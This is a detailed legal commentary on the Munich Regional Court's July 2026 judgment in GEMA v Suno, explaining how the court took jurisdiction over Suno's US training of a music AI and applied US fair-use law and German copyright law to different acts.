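# GEMA v Suno: how a Munich court took jurisdiction over a US music AI company and chose the copyright law to apply

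## The dispute, the judgment and the difference between jurisdiction and applicable law

*GEMA v Suno* is a German copyright case about a service that generates songs. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely for GEMA, the German collecting society for music, against Suno, a company based in the United States (case 42 O 763/25). A collecting society licenses and enforces copyrights for many authors and publishers. German lawyers cite the judgment as LG München I (2026), where LG stands for *Landgericht* (regional court). The judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it.

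The case drew attention because Suno trained its model in the United States and served users in Germany. There is no worldwide copyright, so a song has a German copyright in Germany and an American one in the United States, each with its own exceptions. According to GEMA's statement on the ruling, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, no European court had previously ruled on AI training in the United States.

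### The parties and the facts

GEMA represents more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, and over two million rightsholders worldwide. Suno develops and runs a music generator. A user registers, types in lyrics or a description, picks a style and a title, and receives two recordings within seconds. Users can make ten songs a day for free, or pay 10 dollars a month for 500 songs or 30 dollars for 2,000. Suno released a test version in July 2023, and by May 2024 more than 10 million people had used it. The website is hosted on servers in the United States, but people in Germany can use it like anyone else.

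GEMA sued over versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's generator and over six pieces of music: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of...)". The last song builds on an older mambo by Pérez Prado. GEMA relied only on the refrain, which two later composers wrote, to avoid having to prove that it also held Prado's rights. The court accepted this because the refrain took only a generic riff from the older piece and so counted as a work of its own. For all six pieces, the claim covered only the composition, not the lyrics or recordings. Lyrics had been the subject of GEMA's earlier case against OpenAI, which it won before the same court in November 2025.

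Much of what Suno did was undisputed. It trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including the six pieces. It took them from YouTube by "stream-ripping", or saving streams as permanent files. To do this, it bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", which uses a frequently changing algorithm to hide each file's storage address. The parties disputed what the model retained from its training and who was responsible for the songs it generated.

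For users in Germany, Suno kept the model on an outside provider's edge servers (servers placed near users to shorten response times) in Germany. Much of the German side of the case depends on this, because it puts the model, and whatever the model contains, on German territory. After the hearing, Suno stated that it no longer held any model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in Germany. The court refused to consider the statement because it came too late, and added that only a binding undertaking backed by a penalty could have removed the presumption that Suno would infringe again.

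To gather evidence, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a general style into the service, such as "Schlager" (German popular song) or "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They gave no instructions on melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered 338 prompts for the six pieces, from 4 for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos", and filed one output per piece. The judges found the originals recognisable in all six outputs.

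### The course of the case

GEMA says Suno had not answered repeated requests to take a licence. GEMA's lawyers sent a formal warning on 17 January 2025, and GEMA filed the claim on 21 January.

The request about training copies has the widest international reach of any part of the case, but GEMA added it only on 21 October 2025, nine months after the case began. Suno did not consent to the change. The court allowed it because much of the argument about how the model works and whether GEMA held the rights applied to both the old and the new requests, and deciding them together avoided a second trial.

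At the hearing on 9 March 2026, the judges played all the originals and outputs aloud and heard a witness on who had composed "Daddy Cool". Suno then had until 7 April to file further written pleadings, according to the law firm CMS's case tracker, *GEMA v. Suno* (2024, since updated). The court gave judgment on 31 July.

### The four acts and the order

The court dealt with four acts separately, and did not judge them all by the same law.

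| Act | Place | Law applied | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the songs in order to train the model | United States | US copyright law | Infringement, not excused by fair use |
| Holding copies of the songs in the model's parameters | Germany | German copyright law | Infringement of the reproduction right |
| Offering the service to users | Germany | German copyright law | Unlicensed communication to the public |
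| Producing the six outputs | Germany | German copyright law | Unlicensed reproduction and communication to the public |

Fair use is a defence in US law that permits some unlicensed copying, depending on how a court weighs four factors. The German rules in the other three rows implement EU directives, so the court interpreted them in light of EU case law.

GEMA lost on one point of law. It had argued first that the offer and the outputs infringed the making-available right, which covers letting people call up a work when they choose. The judges held that users who may need up to 176 identical attempts cannot call up a song when they choose. GEMA won on its fallback argument, which relied on the broader right of communication to the public. CMS, however, reports that the outputs infringed the making-available right.

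The order prohibits each act separately. Suno must stop copying the six pieces in the United States to train a music-generating model, stop storing them in such a model in Germany, stop offering them to the public in Germany through the model or the application, and stop reproducing and communicating adaptations like the six outputs. The last prohibition names no country, but GEMA had limited its request to Germany. The court can impose a fine of up to 250,000 euros or detention of up to six months for each breach.

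GEMA asked for protection in two countries, and the court granted it only for those two. Read literally, the first prohibition does not cover training in Canada, and the second does not cover a model on a server in the Netherlands.

Suno must also tell GEMA how far it used the works and what it earned from them. This duty covers the acts in Germany since 1 July 2023 and the training with no starting date. The court declared Suno liable for damages but fixed no sum, because GEMA needs this information to calculate one. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the operative part in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at Suno's expense. Suno must pay the costs of the case and 5,049.70 euros for the warning letter. GEMA may enforce the judgment before it is final only by putting up security of 150,000 euros for each of the four prohibitions and 70,000 euros for information and damages.

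### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When a dispute crosses a border, lawyers ask which court may hear it, which country's law that court must apply, and where the winner can enforce the judgment. Jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a claim, called international jurisdiction when the defendant or the acts are abroad. Applicable law is the law the court must use to decide the claim. A court with jurisdiction may have to apply another country's law, and a judgment that is valid at home may have no force abroad.

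Suppose a publisher in Vienna prints a photograph without permission and sells the book in Austria and Italy. The photographer can sue over both sets of sales in Vienna, because the publisher is based there. The judge applies Austrian copyright law to the Austrian sales and Italian copyright law to the Italian sales, because she seeks protection in each country for the sales made there. If the publisher keeps all its money in a New York bank, collecting any damages is a further problem, separate from jurisdiction and applicable law.

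The judge chose the applicable law under the country-of-protection rule (*Schutzlandprinzip*), which requires a court to judge a copyright claim by the law of the country for whose territory the claimant seeks protection. In the EU, the rule is in Article 8(1) of Rome II, the regulation on which law applies to non-contractual claims such as infringement. The chosen law decides whether the right exists, how far it extends, what counts as an infringement and what remedies follow.

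Rome II, an EU regulation, applies even where it leads to the law of a country outside the EU. GEMA sought protection for the United States against the training and for Germany against the other three acts, so the regulation required LG München I to apply American law to the training and German law to the other acts.

Suno argued that a German court would violate the country-of-protection rule merely by hearing a claim about training in the United States. The judges answered that the rule determines which law applies, not which court may decide. They based their jurisdiction over the training claim on Section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act (VGG), a German provision reserved for collecting societies.

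They also separated deciding a case from enforcing the decision. According to the court, customary international law allows a state to make rules and decide cases about events abroad if it has a genuine link to them. But a state may enforce its decisions only on its own territory, or elsewhere with the consent of the state concerned. An order from Munich about copying in the United States can therefore be within the court's power to make but hard to enforce there.

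**The court judged the American training by US law, not German law.** Many summaries blur this. Bristows' commentary *GEMA v Suno* introduces the case as the first European ruling that training wholly outside the EU can cause "German copyright liability", although it later reports, correctly, that the court assessed the training under US fair use. GEMA says Suno breached both US and German legislation, which is accurate as long as each law is matched to the conduct it was applied to. The chairman of GEMA's supervisory board went further and said that "we can now enforce our rights in countries including the United States", which conflates the power to decide a case with the power to enforce the decision.

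The judges took jurisdiction over a claim about copying in the United States, but they applied US copyright law to it and worked out for themselves what that law required. This was unusual, but less sweeping than applying German copyright law, which would have extended German law to conduct in the United States.

### How GEMA came to hold the rights

Whether the composers had validly passed their rights to GEMA was a question about contracts, so the court applied the law governing those contracts rather than the country-of-protection rule. Under Rome I, the EU regulation on contracts, this is usually the law of the country where the party providing the characteristic service is based. GEMA provides that service because it is obliged to exploit the rights it receives, so German law applied. GEMA could therefore rely on the same German contracts for the American claim too.

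GEMA had prepared for this by signing supplementary agreements with composers, their representatives and music publishers between September 2024 and October 2025. These gave it the exclusive right to use the works in AI systems, including for training and in outputs. Some of the composers had died. The daughter and former manager of Frank Farian, the composer of "Daddy Cool", signed under a power of attorney, and the son of Fred Jay, a co-author of "Rasputin", signed as his heir.

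Suno argued that these agreements were unfair standard terms. The court replied that the transfer of rights was the purpose of the contracts, which the parties had made specifically for this litigation, and that the terms were clear enough. Suno also suggested that the rights lay with International Copyright Enterprise, a joint licensing body of GEMA and its British and Swedish counterparts, or with the Harry Fox Agency in the United States. The court found that International Copyright Enterprise acts in the societies' names without acquiring their rights, and it dismissed the argument about the Harry Fox Agency as speculation.

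Suno's objection about "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" was stronger. Only two of the songs' three writers, Marian Gold and Bernhard Lloyd, signed. Under Section 8(2) of the German Copyright Act, co-authors can grant exclusive rights only together, so the court accepted that the two could not transfer such rights to GEMA. But a co-author acting alone may seek an injunction against an infringer, or authorise someone else with a legitimate interest to seek one. The judges read the failed transfer as at least such an authorisation. Gold and Lloyd had also signed an express authorisation shortly before the hearing.

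This almost certainly explains why the injunctions cover all six pieces, but the duties to give information and pay damages cover only "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and the "Mambo No. 5" refrain. GEMA had claimed information and damages only for those four. The judgment doesn't record GEMA's reason for leaving out the other two songs, but they are the only two with a missing signature, and the court described the power to act without the third author as a power to seek injunctions.

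## Training in the United States: why the Munich court could hear the claim

Suno did not dispute the Munich court's jurisdiction over acts in Germany. It objected only to the training claim, saying the training took place exclusively in the United States and had no connection to Germany. The court rejected that objection by combining an unwritten principle about German venue rules with a provision from the 1960s that was drafted with travelling event organisers in mind.

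### How a rule on local courts becomes a rule on international jurisdiction

Brussels I bis, the EU regulation on which member state's courts may hear a civil claim, mainly covers defendants domiciled in the EU, so it did not apply to Suno, a company from Cambridge, Massachusetts. No treaty applied either. The question therefore fell under German law, which has no general statute on when German courts may hear claims against defendants from outside the EU.

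Where no express provision settles international jurisdiction, German courts apply a principle called double functionality. The Code of Civil Procedure (ZPO) contains rules on which local court hears a case. If one of those rules assigns the case to a court in Germany, German courts treat it as giving them international jurisdiction too. Schilken's civil procedure textbook, *Zivilprozessrecht*, describes this as the prevailing view and adds that international jurisdiction usually depends on some link between the parties and Germany.

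Section 32 ZPO assigns claims about wrongful acts to the court for the district where the act took place. If a visitor from Toronto damages a parked car in Cologne, the claim goes to the court in Cologne. Under the principle of double functionality, the same rule also establishes that German courts have jurisdiction over the claim in the first place.

The principle also covers venue rules in other statutes. LG München I cited a 2017 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied it to Section 215 of the Insurance Contract Act, which lets policyholders sue where they live.

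Under Section 131(1) VGG, a collecting society can sue over rights it manages only in the court for the district where the infringer committed the act or the court at the infringer's home. Judges locate the act under Section 32 ZPO. To establish jurisdiction, the society only has to allege facts that, if true, would amount to an infringement in the district. GEMA alleged that Suno offered its generator throughout Germany, including Munich, and that the generator produced infringing songs. These allegations gave the Munich court jurisdiction over the German acts.

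### From the German acts to the American training

Under section 131(2), a society that has several disputes with the same infringer may bring all its claims in one court if paragraph 1 gives different courts jurisdiction over them, and it may choose any of those courts. *KI-Flash* (2026), the law firm SKW Schwarz's summary of the ruling, notes that only the infringer has to be the same. The judges accepted that the acts may even be unrelated.

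The court was already hearing the German claims, and it read paragraph 2 as allowing GEMA to add the claim about copying in the United States. It also applied double functionality to paragraph 2, concluding that because this German venue rule gave Munich venue for the training claim, the court had international jurisdiction over that claim too.

Suno replied that paragraph 2 lets a society choose between courts only if Germany already has international jurisdiction on some other ground. The judges found no such condition in the wording. They said the wording also does not require every infringing act to have taken place in Germany.

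This is the most vulnerable step in the court's reasoning. GEMA can combine claims under paragraph 2 only if paragraph 1 makes different courts competent for them. For the training, paragraph 1 points to the place of the copying and to Suno's home, both in the United States. The "different courts" would therefore be LG München I and, for example, a court in Massachusetts. But only American law, not a German statute, can make an American court competent. Also, under ordinary double functionality, a venue rule that points abroad gives German courts no jurisdiction. If the visitor had damaged the car in Toronto, Section 32 would point to Toronto, and nobody would infer that a German court could hear the claim.

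The reading can still be defended, because German courts already apply their own venue rules to foreign courts hypothetically. Before they recognise a foreign judgment, Section 328 ZPO requires them to check whether the foreign court would have had jurisdiction under German rules. On the same approach, paragraph 1 would only identify a Massachusetts court as the one German rules would have picked, without giving it any power. The judges did not make this argument but relied on the absence of any words limiting the provision to Germany. That is weak evidence, because the drafters of a statute about local venue had little reason to mention other countries.

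Tobias Lutzi analysed the provision in *Muscles from Munich* (2026) the day after the hearing, more than four months before the judgment. He considered it "clearly aimed at allocating local jurisdiction within Germany" but found nothing in the wording that excluded an international reading. He questioned whether there were "different courts" at all, since training a model may have only one place of infringement. He answered that paragraph 2 concerns all proceedings against the same infringer, so infringing outputs streamed in Germany should count as well. The court took essentially this route, which the wording permits but does not require.

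### The travelling organiser

Suno also relied on the provision's history. Section 131 VGG carried over Section 17 of an earlier act on collecting societies with only editorial changes. The government's 1962 bill to the Bundestag had given Section 17 the heading "exclusive jurisdiction".

According to the explanatory notes to that bill, as summarised by the judges, the legislature introduced the section because the Berlin courts always let the collecting society sue at its own seat when someone performed music without a licence. This was hard on organisers, so the legislature moved the forum to the place where the infringement happened. It then added paragraph 2 so that the change would not make enforcement too laborious for the societies. The notes gave the example of an organiser who goes from place to place and infringes repeatedly.

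The judges answered that the legislature had deliberately worded the rule abstractly and that nothing confined it to travelling organisers. They cited a 1969 Federal Court of Justice decision about a festival tent business. They said paragraph 2 was meant to help societies pursue an infringer who acts in several places, and that this purpose fitted the case against Suno.

But a rule that covers more than fairground operators may still apply only within Germany. The organiser in the 1962 example moved between German court districts, so at worst paragraph 2 made him defend a case in another German town, under the same law and procedure. Suno had to defend in a German court what it had done in the United States.

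The law firm Freshfields makes a similar criticism in *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026), which calls the court's interpretation "experimental" and argues that earlier decisions on double functionality concerned cases with a strong connection to Germany. The insurance example supports this argument. Jurisdiction under Section 215 depends on where the policyholder lives, so a German court has jurisdiction under that section only when the policyholder lives in Germany. For the training claim, the decisive fact under Section 131(1) is the place of copying, which is in the United States.

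The judges did not discuss a further difficulty in the provision's history. The legislature wrote it to stop collecting societies from suing everyone at their own seat. In 1962 an organiser played music in one hall at a time, so the infringement took place in a particular town. An online service open to all of Germany operates in every court district. A collecting society can therefore still sue such a service at the society's own seat, and on the Munich court's reading it can bring its foreign claims there too. Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar, describes Munich as GEMA's home territory in TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno: Another landmark AI copyright case from Germany*.

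### A home court for the claimant

Lawyers call a forum exorbitant if it rests on a link too weak to be fair to the defendant. A common example is a *forum actoris*, which lets claimants sue in their home courts. Lutzi wrote that reading Section 131(2) as a rule on international jurisdiction would create a "clearly exorbitant forum actoris" for German collecting societies. He added that their peculiar nature might justify it, because German law regulates them heavily and obliges them to grant licences on appropriate terms.

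The judges cited Lutzi for the justification and concluded that their reading did not lead to excessive jurisdiction. They did not mention that he had called the forum exorbitant.

Section 131 does not list the society's seat as a forum. In *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* on the Transnational Litigation Blog, Marketa Trimble, a law professor at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, gives it as one of the two forums in paragraph 1, but the statute refers to the infringer's home court. The society gets a home forum only indirectly, when the infringer has also acted there.

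The case for a special forum rests on how German law regulates collecting societies. A society needs a state permit and is subject to state supervision. The *VGG Referentenentwurf*, the ministry's draft of the current act, kept both requirements from the earlier law. A society must also license its repertoire to anyone who asks and accepts appropriate terms, a duty the government's bill retained for the benefit of users, as the Bundestag papers show. Unlike an ordinary copyright owner, GEMA therefore generally cannot refuse a licence. A company that copies GEMA's repertoire without asking has passed up a licence it could have demanded, so the law might reasonably make it easier for the society to sue.

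That is a good reason to give societies some procedural advantage, but it does not settle how much. The table of contents of the 1962 bill already lists a duty to license in Section 11 and a supervisory authority in Section 18. The legislature therefore expected societies to be regulated when it took away the forum at the society's seat. It thought that regulation was compatible with letting societies combine claims, but not with making every infringer defend a case at the society's seat.

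The judges also stressed that only collecting societies can use the provision, a limit that the law firm Reed Smith (2026) noted on the day of the judgment. Record labels and music publishers cannot rely on it. This keeps the number of claimants small but does not limit the claims each can bring in Munich.

Trimble attributes the Munich court's jurisdiction to German copyright policy. In Germany, copyright always begins with a human author, who cannot assign it, and the law treats authors as the weaker party. Under normal rules, she writes, a German court would have decided only on infringements in Germany, but German law "seems to permit" a broader ruling for collecting societies. She compares the German rule with a French provision that gives French courts jurisdiction over some claims by composers whose music appears in films and other audiovisual works. The comparison is imperfect because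 authors themselves can use the French rule, whereas Kristina Bach, who wrote "Atemlos", could not have used Section 131 to sue Suno in her own name.

The court also relied on the proper administration of justice and on efficiency, which it had also relied on when it let GEMA add the training claim late. But efficiency is usually a reason to join claims that a court already has the power to hear, and Suno was disputing that power.

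### The argument from international law

Suno argued that the court's reading also breached international law. The judges replied that Germany had the genuine link that international law requires. They said such a link can exist when events abroad have effects within the state deciding the case, harm its citizens, threaten its important legal interests, or are of a kind outlawed worldwide.

They chose the threat to important interests, which lawyers call the protective principle. They explained very briefly that the link follows from this principle because Section 131(2) makes enforcement easier for a society that manages many people's rights collectively.

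The principle fits the training claim poorly. States normally invoke it against acts such as counterfeiting their currency or spying on them, whereas this claim concerned private rights in six pieces of music under American law. The judges may have regarded a working system of collective licensing as the German interest at stake, but they did not say so or explain how copying in the United States threatened it.

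Two other links on the court's own list would have supported jurisdiction better. Most of the composers were German, so the copying affected German citizens. The copying also had effects in Germany, because it produced the model that Suno stored and offered there. The court's conclusion may therefore be right even though its reason is weak. However, relying on effects would have tied jurisdiction over the training to what the training caused in Germany, whereas the court read paragraph 2 as requiring no connection between the acts.

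American criticism has focused on comity, the practice by which courts hold back out of respect for other states. *Throwing comity to the wind* (2026), a post on the US copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, objects that countries usually leave conduct abroad to the courts of the place where it happened. It cites the EU's own brief in *Abitron v. Hetronic*, a US Supreme Court trademark case. The post was written before its author had seen the full Munich judgment.

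*Abitron* is only partly comparable. It concerned whether American trademark law applied to sales outside the United States, whereas the Munich judges applied American law to copying in America. The remaining objection is that a foreign court ruled on American conduct when American courts were available. This objection carries little weight in German procedure, because a German court with jurisdiction has no general discretion to decline a case in favour of a better-placed court abroad.

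Guadamuz mainly worries about the order itself. He accepts that German courts can deal with infringing outputs in Germany, but is less willing to accept that they can forbid conduct in the United States that may be fair use there. He doubts that this part of the ruling will survive, although he says he has not yet worked through the jurisdiction question in detail.

### Whether courts must read special forums narrowly

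Suno's remaining objection was that a defendant is normally entitled to be sued in its home courts, so courts must read every exception narrowly. The judges called this an "alleged" general principle and said the decisions Suno cited did not establish it. In their view, those decisions only prevented a court with jurisdiction over a wrongful act from also hearing other kinds of claims, such as contract claims. All of GEMA's claims concerned wrongful acts.

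This was too dismissive, because one of the decisions, the European Court of Justice's 1988 judgment in *Kalfelis*, does state that special forums are exceptions to the defendant's home forum and that courts must interpret them restrictively. The Munich judges would have done better to answer that *Kalfelis* interpreted the Brussels Convention, the forerunner of Brussels I bis, and that neither the convention nor the regulation decides when Germany has jurisdiction over an American company. The principle was therefore persuasive at most.

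Suno also cited a 1965 decision of the Federal Court of Justice to show that defendants have a special interest in litigating in their own country. The judges replied that the decision only allowed parties to appeal when a court had wrongly assumed international jurisdiction. That still helps Suno, because a higher court can review the ruling on jurisdiction.

### The fallback: a sufficient link to Germany

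The judges gave a second reason in case a higher court restricted Section 131(2). They borrowed it from the case law on Section 23 ZPO, which allows claimants to sue a defendant who has no home in Germany wherever that defendant has property in the country. Taken literally, Section 23 would let anyone sue a foreign company in Frankfurt over any matter just because it had a bank account there. The Federal Court of Justice therefore requires the dispute to have a sufficient connection to Germany, and the Munich court cited the Federal Court's 1991 and 2012 decisions.

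The judges said that if Section 131(2) needed the same restriction, GEMA's claim would satisfy it, because GEMA is based in Germany, most of the authors are German, and the infringements in the two countries are closely connected in substance.

Freshfields finds this "hardly convincing" because a claimant's seat is generally irrelevant to international jurisdiction. The firm argues that the authors' nationality should not matter either, since the rights in question are American. It adds that the court cannot have thought nationality decisive, because it did not treat the German and non-German authors differently.

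These criticisms are sound. GEMA's seat is the same in every case it brings, and most of its cases probably involve German authors, so a test based on those two facts would exclude almost nothing. But Freshfields does not address the court's best reason, which is the connection between the acts. Suno stored and offered in Germany the same model it had built from the American copies. A higher court could keep the result but narrow the rule by requiring this connection.

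GEMA also relied on Section 23 directly, as an alternative basis for jurisdiction. Suno responded that Section 131 is exclusive and more specific, and therefore displaces Section 23. The court did not have to decide this point, because it had already found jurisdiction under Section 131.

The question could return on appeal. Lutzi reports that in other contexts, scholars have argued against treating exclusive local jurisdiction as exclusive internationally, because this could prevent Germany from recognising foreign judgments. Suno's two positions are also hard to reconcile. When GEMA relied on Section 131(2), Suno argued that it had no international effect, but Suno also argued that Section 131 could still block another international forum. If a higher court held that Section 131 concerns only the division of work between German courts, it would have good reason to let GEMA rely on Section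 23 instead.

GEMA would then have to show that Suno has property in Germany. The edge servers would not be enough on their own, since they belong to an outside provider, and the court made no finding about other assets. Section 23 also requires the dispute to have a sufficient connection to Germany, and the court has already said that it does.

### What happens without an infringement in Germany

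The judges acknowledged that no German court would have had local or international jurisdiction if none of the infringing acts had taken place in Germany. Section 131(2) lets a society add claims only to a case that a German court can already hear. Training in the United States therefore cannot, on its own, bring a company before a Munich court under this provision.

The table applies the court's reading to Suno's actual conduct and three invented variations. In all four cases, a collecting society sues over training in the United States.

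| Situation | Alleged infringement in Germany | Jurisdiction over the training under Section 131(2) |
|---|---|---|
| The company stores the model in Germany and serves users there (the actual case) | Stored copies, offer of the service, outputs | Yes |
| The company keeps the model in the United States but serves users in Germany | Offer of the service, outputs | Yes |
| The company has never stored the model in Germany or served users there | None | No |
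| The company has never stored the model in Germany or served users there, but plays the society's songs without a licence at a Berlin trade fair | Public performance of the songs | Yes, in Berlin, unless courts require a connection between the acts |

Moving the model to servers outside Germany would therefore not have protected Suno from the training claim, because the service and its outputs would still have provided a basis for jurisdiction. Blocking German users later would not have helped either, because Section 131(1) refers to the place where the infringer committed the act, and Suno had already served users in Germany. To avoid jurisdiction on this basis, a company would have to stay out of the German market from the start.

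The trade fair example shows that, under the court's main reasoning, a single unlicensed performance in Berlin would open the way to a claim about the training of a model that no one in Germany had ever used. The fallback test would probably prevent this if courts required a close connection between the acts and did not treat the society's seat and its members' nationality as enough.

The limit may also be easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a society only has to allege an infringement plausibly, not prove it, to establish jurisdiction over the German acts. Suppose a company has filters that reliably stop its model from producing recognisable songs, and a society sues anyway, alleging that some get through. The court would have jurisdiction over that claim and, through paragraph 2, over the training. If the evidence then showed that the filters worked and the German claim failed, the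 court might be left with only the claim about American training, which it could hear only because of the German one. GEMA won on all the German acts, so the judges did not have to say whether they would still have decided the training claim if it had lost.

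## Training in the United States: how the court applied American copyright law

Under the country-of-protection rule, the court had to apply US copyright law to the training claim. In July 2026 no American appeals court had yet ruled on whether training an AI model on copyrighted works is fair use. The Munich judges held that Suno's training was not fair use, mainly because its generator had produced recordings that closely resembled the six pieces.

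### How a German court finds foreign law

A German court has to know German law without the parties' help. For foreign law, Section 293 ZPO requires the court to find out the rules on its own initiative, including how foreign courts apply them. It may commission an expert opinion or do its own research, and it should consider speed and cost.

LG München I refused Suno's request for an expert opinion. The judges worked from the text of the US Copyright Act, American decisions (many of them filed by the parties) and the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. They said that where American practice offers no guidance, German judges can and must interpret the American rule themselves.

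Suno is based in Massachusetts, which belongs to the First Circuit, a regional US appeals court. The judges cited no First Circuit decision, a gap an expert might have filled. They relied on the Supreme Court and on lower courts elsewhere, mostly in California. The gap matters because the Supreme Court, whose rulings bind every American court, has not ruled on AI training, and lower courts in different regions can disagree.

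The judges assessed the facts under German rules of evidence, as any German court would. Their finding that the model had memorised the songs therefore also applied to the American part of the case. In an American court, the parties would first have had to exchange internal documents, and a jury might have decided how similar the outputs were.

### GEMA's rights in the United States

Suno argued that GEMA had no American rights to enforce. GEMA has a reciprocal agreement with the Harry Fox Agency, a US licensing body, covering mechanical rights (the rights to reproduce a composition in recordings). Suno inferred from this agreement that GEMA had transferred all its American online rights to the agency, so only the agency could sue.

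GEMA replied that the agreement grants no exclusive rights and does not cover online use. It said the agency only lets foreign societies opt in to licence offers from American companies, and then grants the licence in GEMA's name. This matters because under 17 U.S.C. 501(b) the owner of an exclusive right may sue, and an owner who appoints an agent to grant licences remains the owner. The court accepted GEMA's account and said that GEMA's 2024/2025 yearbook, which Suno had offered as evidence, did not support Suno's theory.

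The court's reasoning was weaker for "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", for which one of the three writers had not signed. The judges cited a 2025 California decision, *Tempo Music v. Miley Cyrus*, for the rule that American co-authors can sue separately and pass that right on to a successor. But on the court's own findings, GEMA held no exclusive rights in these two songs, only an authorisation to sue. American courts, most prominently the Ninth Circuit in *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), have refused to let someone sue who holds only a right to sue and no share in the copyright. The Munich court could have replied that German procedural law determines who may sue in another person's name before a German court, but it did not discuss the point.

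### The copies Suno made

American law gives the owner of a musical work the exclusive right to reproduce it in "phonorecords", objects in which sounds are fixed. Copying a recording therefore also copies the composition on it, which is why GEMA could sue without owning any recordings. Suno downloaded the six pieces, converted and formatted the files, and made backups. The court counted all of these as reproductions. It relied on *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit held that the reproduction right also covers copies made as an intermediate technical step.

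The judges did not decide whether the trained model itself is a copy under American law. GEMA challenged the stored model only under German law, so its claim under American law covered the copying done for and during training.

### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Suno relied on two June 2025 decisions by federal trial judges in California. Both concerned books used to train language models, and both held that the training was fair use.

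In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training spectacularly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books. But the authors had not alleged that the model reproduced their books for users, and Alsup wrote that if the outputs had been infringing, "Authors would have a different case". He separately held that Anthropic had infringed copyright by downloading pirated books to build a permanent library. Anthropic settled that part of the dispute, and a court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. SKW Schwarz puts the settlement at about 3,000 dollars for each of roughly 482,000 books.

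In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought training without permission would often be illegal, because generated works could flood the market and weaken the incentive to create. He ruled for Meta because the authors presented no evidence of such harm. Even with prompts designed to extract training text, Meta's model produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books.

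The Munich judges accepted both American decisions and treated Suno's case as different on its facts. PPC Land, a trade publication, says they "distinguished rather than defied" them. GEMA had shown the court closely similar outputs, but the authors in California had not shown any to theirs.

| Factor | *Bartz* (training copies) | *Kadrey* | Suno in Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
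| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Favours fair use, for lack of contrary evidence | Against |

### Purpose and character of the use

For the first fair use factor, the judges followed *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court asked whether the specific use has a further purpose or a different character from the original. A court must weigh how different the use is against how commercial it is. If a commercial use serves much the same purpose as the original, the user needs some other justification for copying.

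Suno said that it had copied the songs to extract information about style and structure, not to offer them for listening. The judges replied that the test under *Warhol* is the objective purpose of the use, not the user's intent. They agreed that training a music generator can "undoubtedly" be transformative. But Suno's model had memorised these six songs and produced recordings for people to listen to as they would the originals. The use was also commercial, since Suno sells subscriptions and had paid nothing for the music.

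Suno also objected that the outputs could not infringe GEMA's rights because GEMA had requested them itself. The judges answered that GEMA was suing over the training copies and using the outputs only as evidence of those copies.

This answer fits badly with the rest of the judges' reasoning. Nobody disputed that Suno had copied the songs for training, so GEMA did not need outputs to prove it. The judges used the outputs mainly to decide what the training was for. A critic can therefore say that they merged two uses, copying millions of songs to build a tool and generating six recordings with it, and judged the copying by the recordings.

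American courts do, however, consider what the public receives. In the *Google Books* case, the Second Circuit allowed whole books to be scanned partly because users saw only short snippets, and both California judges said that infringing outputs could change the result. The Munich judges were right to consider the outputs, but it is less certain that six outputs should outweigh everything else the model does.

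Under American law, the outputs could infringe only if they were "substantially similar" to the originals. The judges held that this standard matches the European one, under which a listener must be able to recognise protected elements of the original. The two tests overlap, but a listener can recognise a song from a few notes, and American law also requires the protected material taken to be substantial. The outputs would probably meet both tests, given the judges' detailed comparison of the six pieces, but the judges should have applied the American test separately.

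*Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, a commentary by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, expects an appeal to focus on the finding that GEMA's prompts were simple and open-ended. Suno says that full lyrics largely dictate a song's rhythm and melodic outline. The judges noted that GEMA had repeated identical prompts without refining them and had given no musical instructions. Repeating a prompt unchanged does not steer the model, but it gave GEMA more outputs to choose from, and GEMA says it filed the most striking ones. This selection has little bearing on whether the model can reproduce the songs, but it matters a good deal when judging how often it does, which matters most for the fourth fair use factor.

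### Nature of the works and amount copied

The second factor went against Suno because songs are creative works, which copyright protects more strongly than factual ones. Suno pointed out that the songs had already been published. The judges replied that publication status matters mainly when a work is unpublished, because copying it is then hardly ever fair. *Kadrey* supports them, since Chhabria rejected the argument that a model only learns statistical relationships, reasoning that those relationships are themselves a product of the authors' creative expression.

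On the third factor, Suno had copied each recording in full. American courts have allowed full copying where the copies stayed inside a technical process and the copier needed them to reach unprotected material, such as a software interface. The judges held that Suno met neither condition, because the songs had reached the public through the outputs and Suno had not shown why it needed these six in particular.

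That last requirement is too strict. Suno explained that a model needs complete recordings to learn how a song develops over several minutes. The judges dismissed this as a statement about music in general. No developer could show that a model needed "Daddy Cool" in particular, because any single song in a collection of millions is dispensable. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria did not ask Meta for such proof. He accepted that copying whole books was reasonable because models improve with high-quality text. The court's point about the outputs was enough to distinguish that case, and the court would have done better to rely on that point alone.

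### Effect on the market

The fourth factor is whether the use harms the market for the original or its value. The California judges disagreed about whether competition from new works counts as harm. Alsup thought it did not, whereas Chhabria thought large numbers of competing works could count even if none resembled the originals. The Munich judges did not have to choose between these views because they relied on direct substitution, in which a listener plays a near-copy instead of the original, and both California judges accepted that this would count. GEMA chose not to claim losses in the market for training licences, another contested theory of harm.

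Suno had to prove that there was no harm. It asked the court to apply a German rule that would have required GEMA to disclose licence fees or revenue for each song and show that they had fallen. The judges refused because the law that governs the claim also determines who bears the burden of proof, and American law puts that burden on the party relying on fair use.

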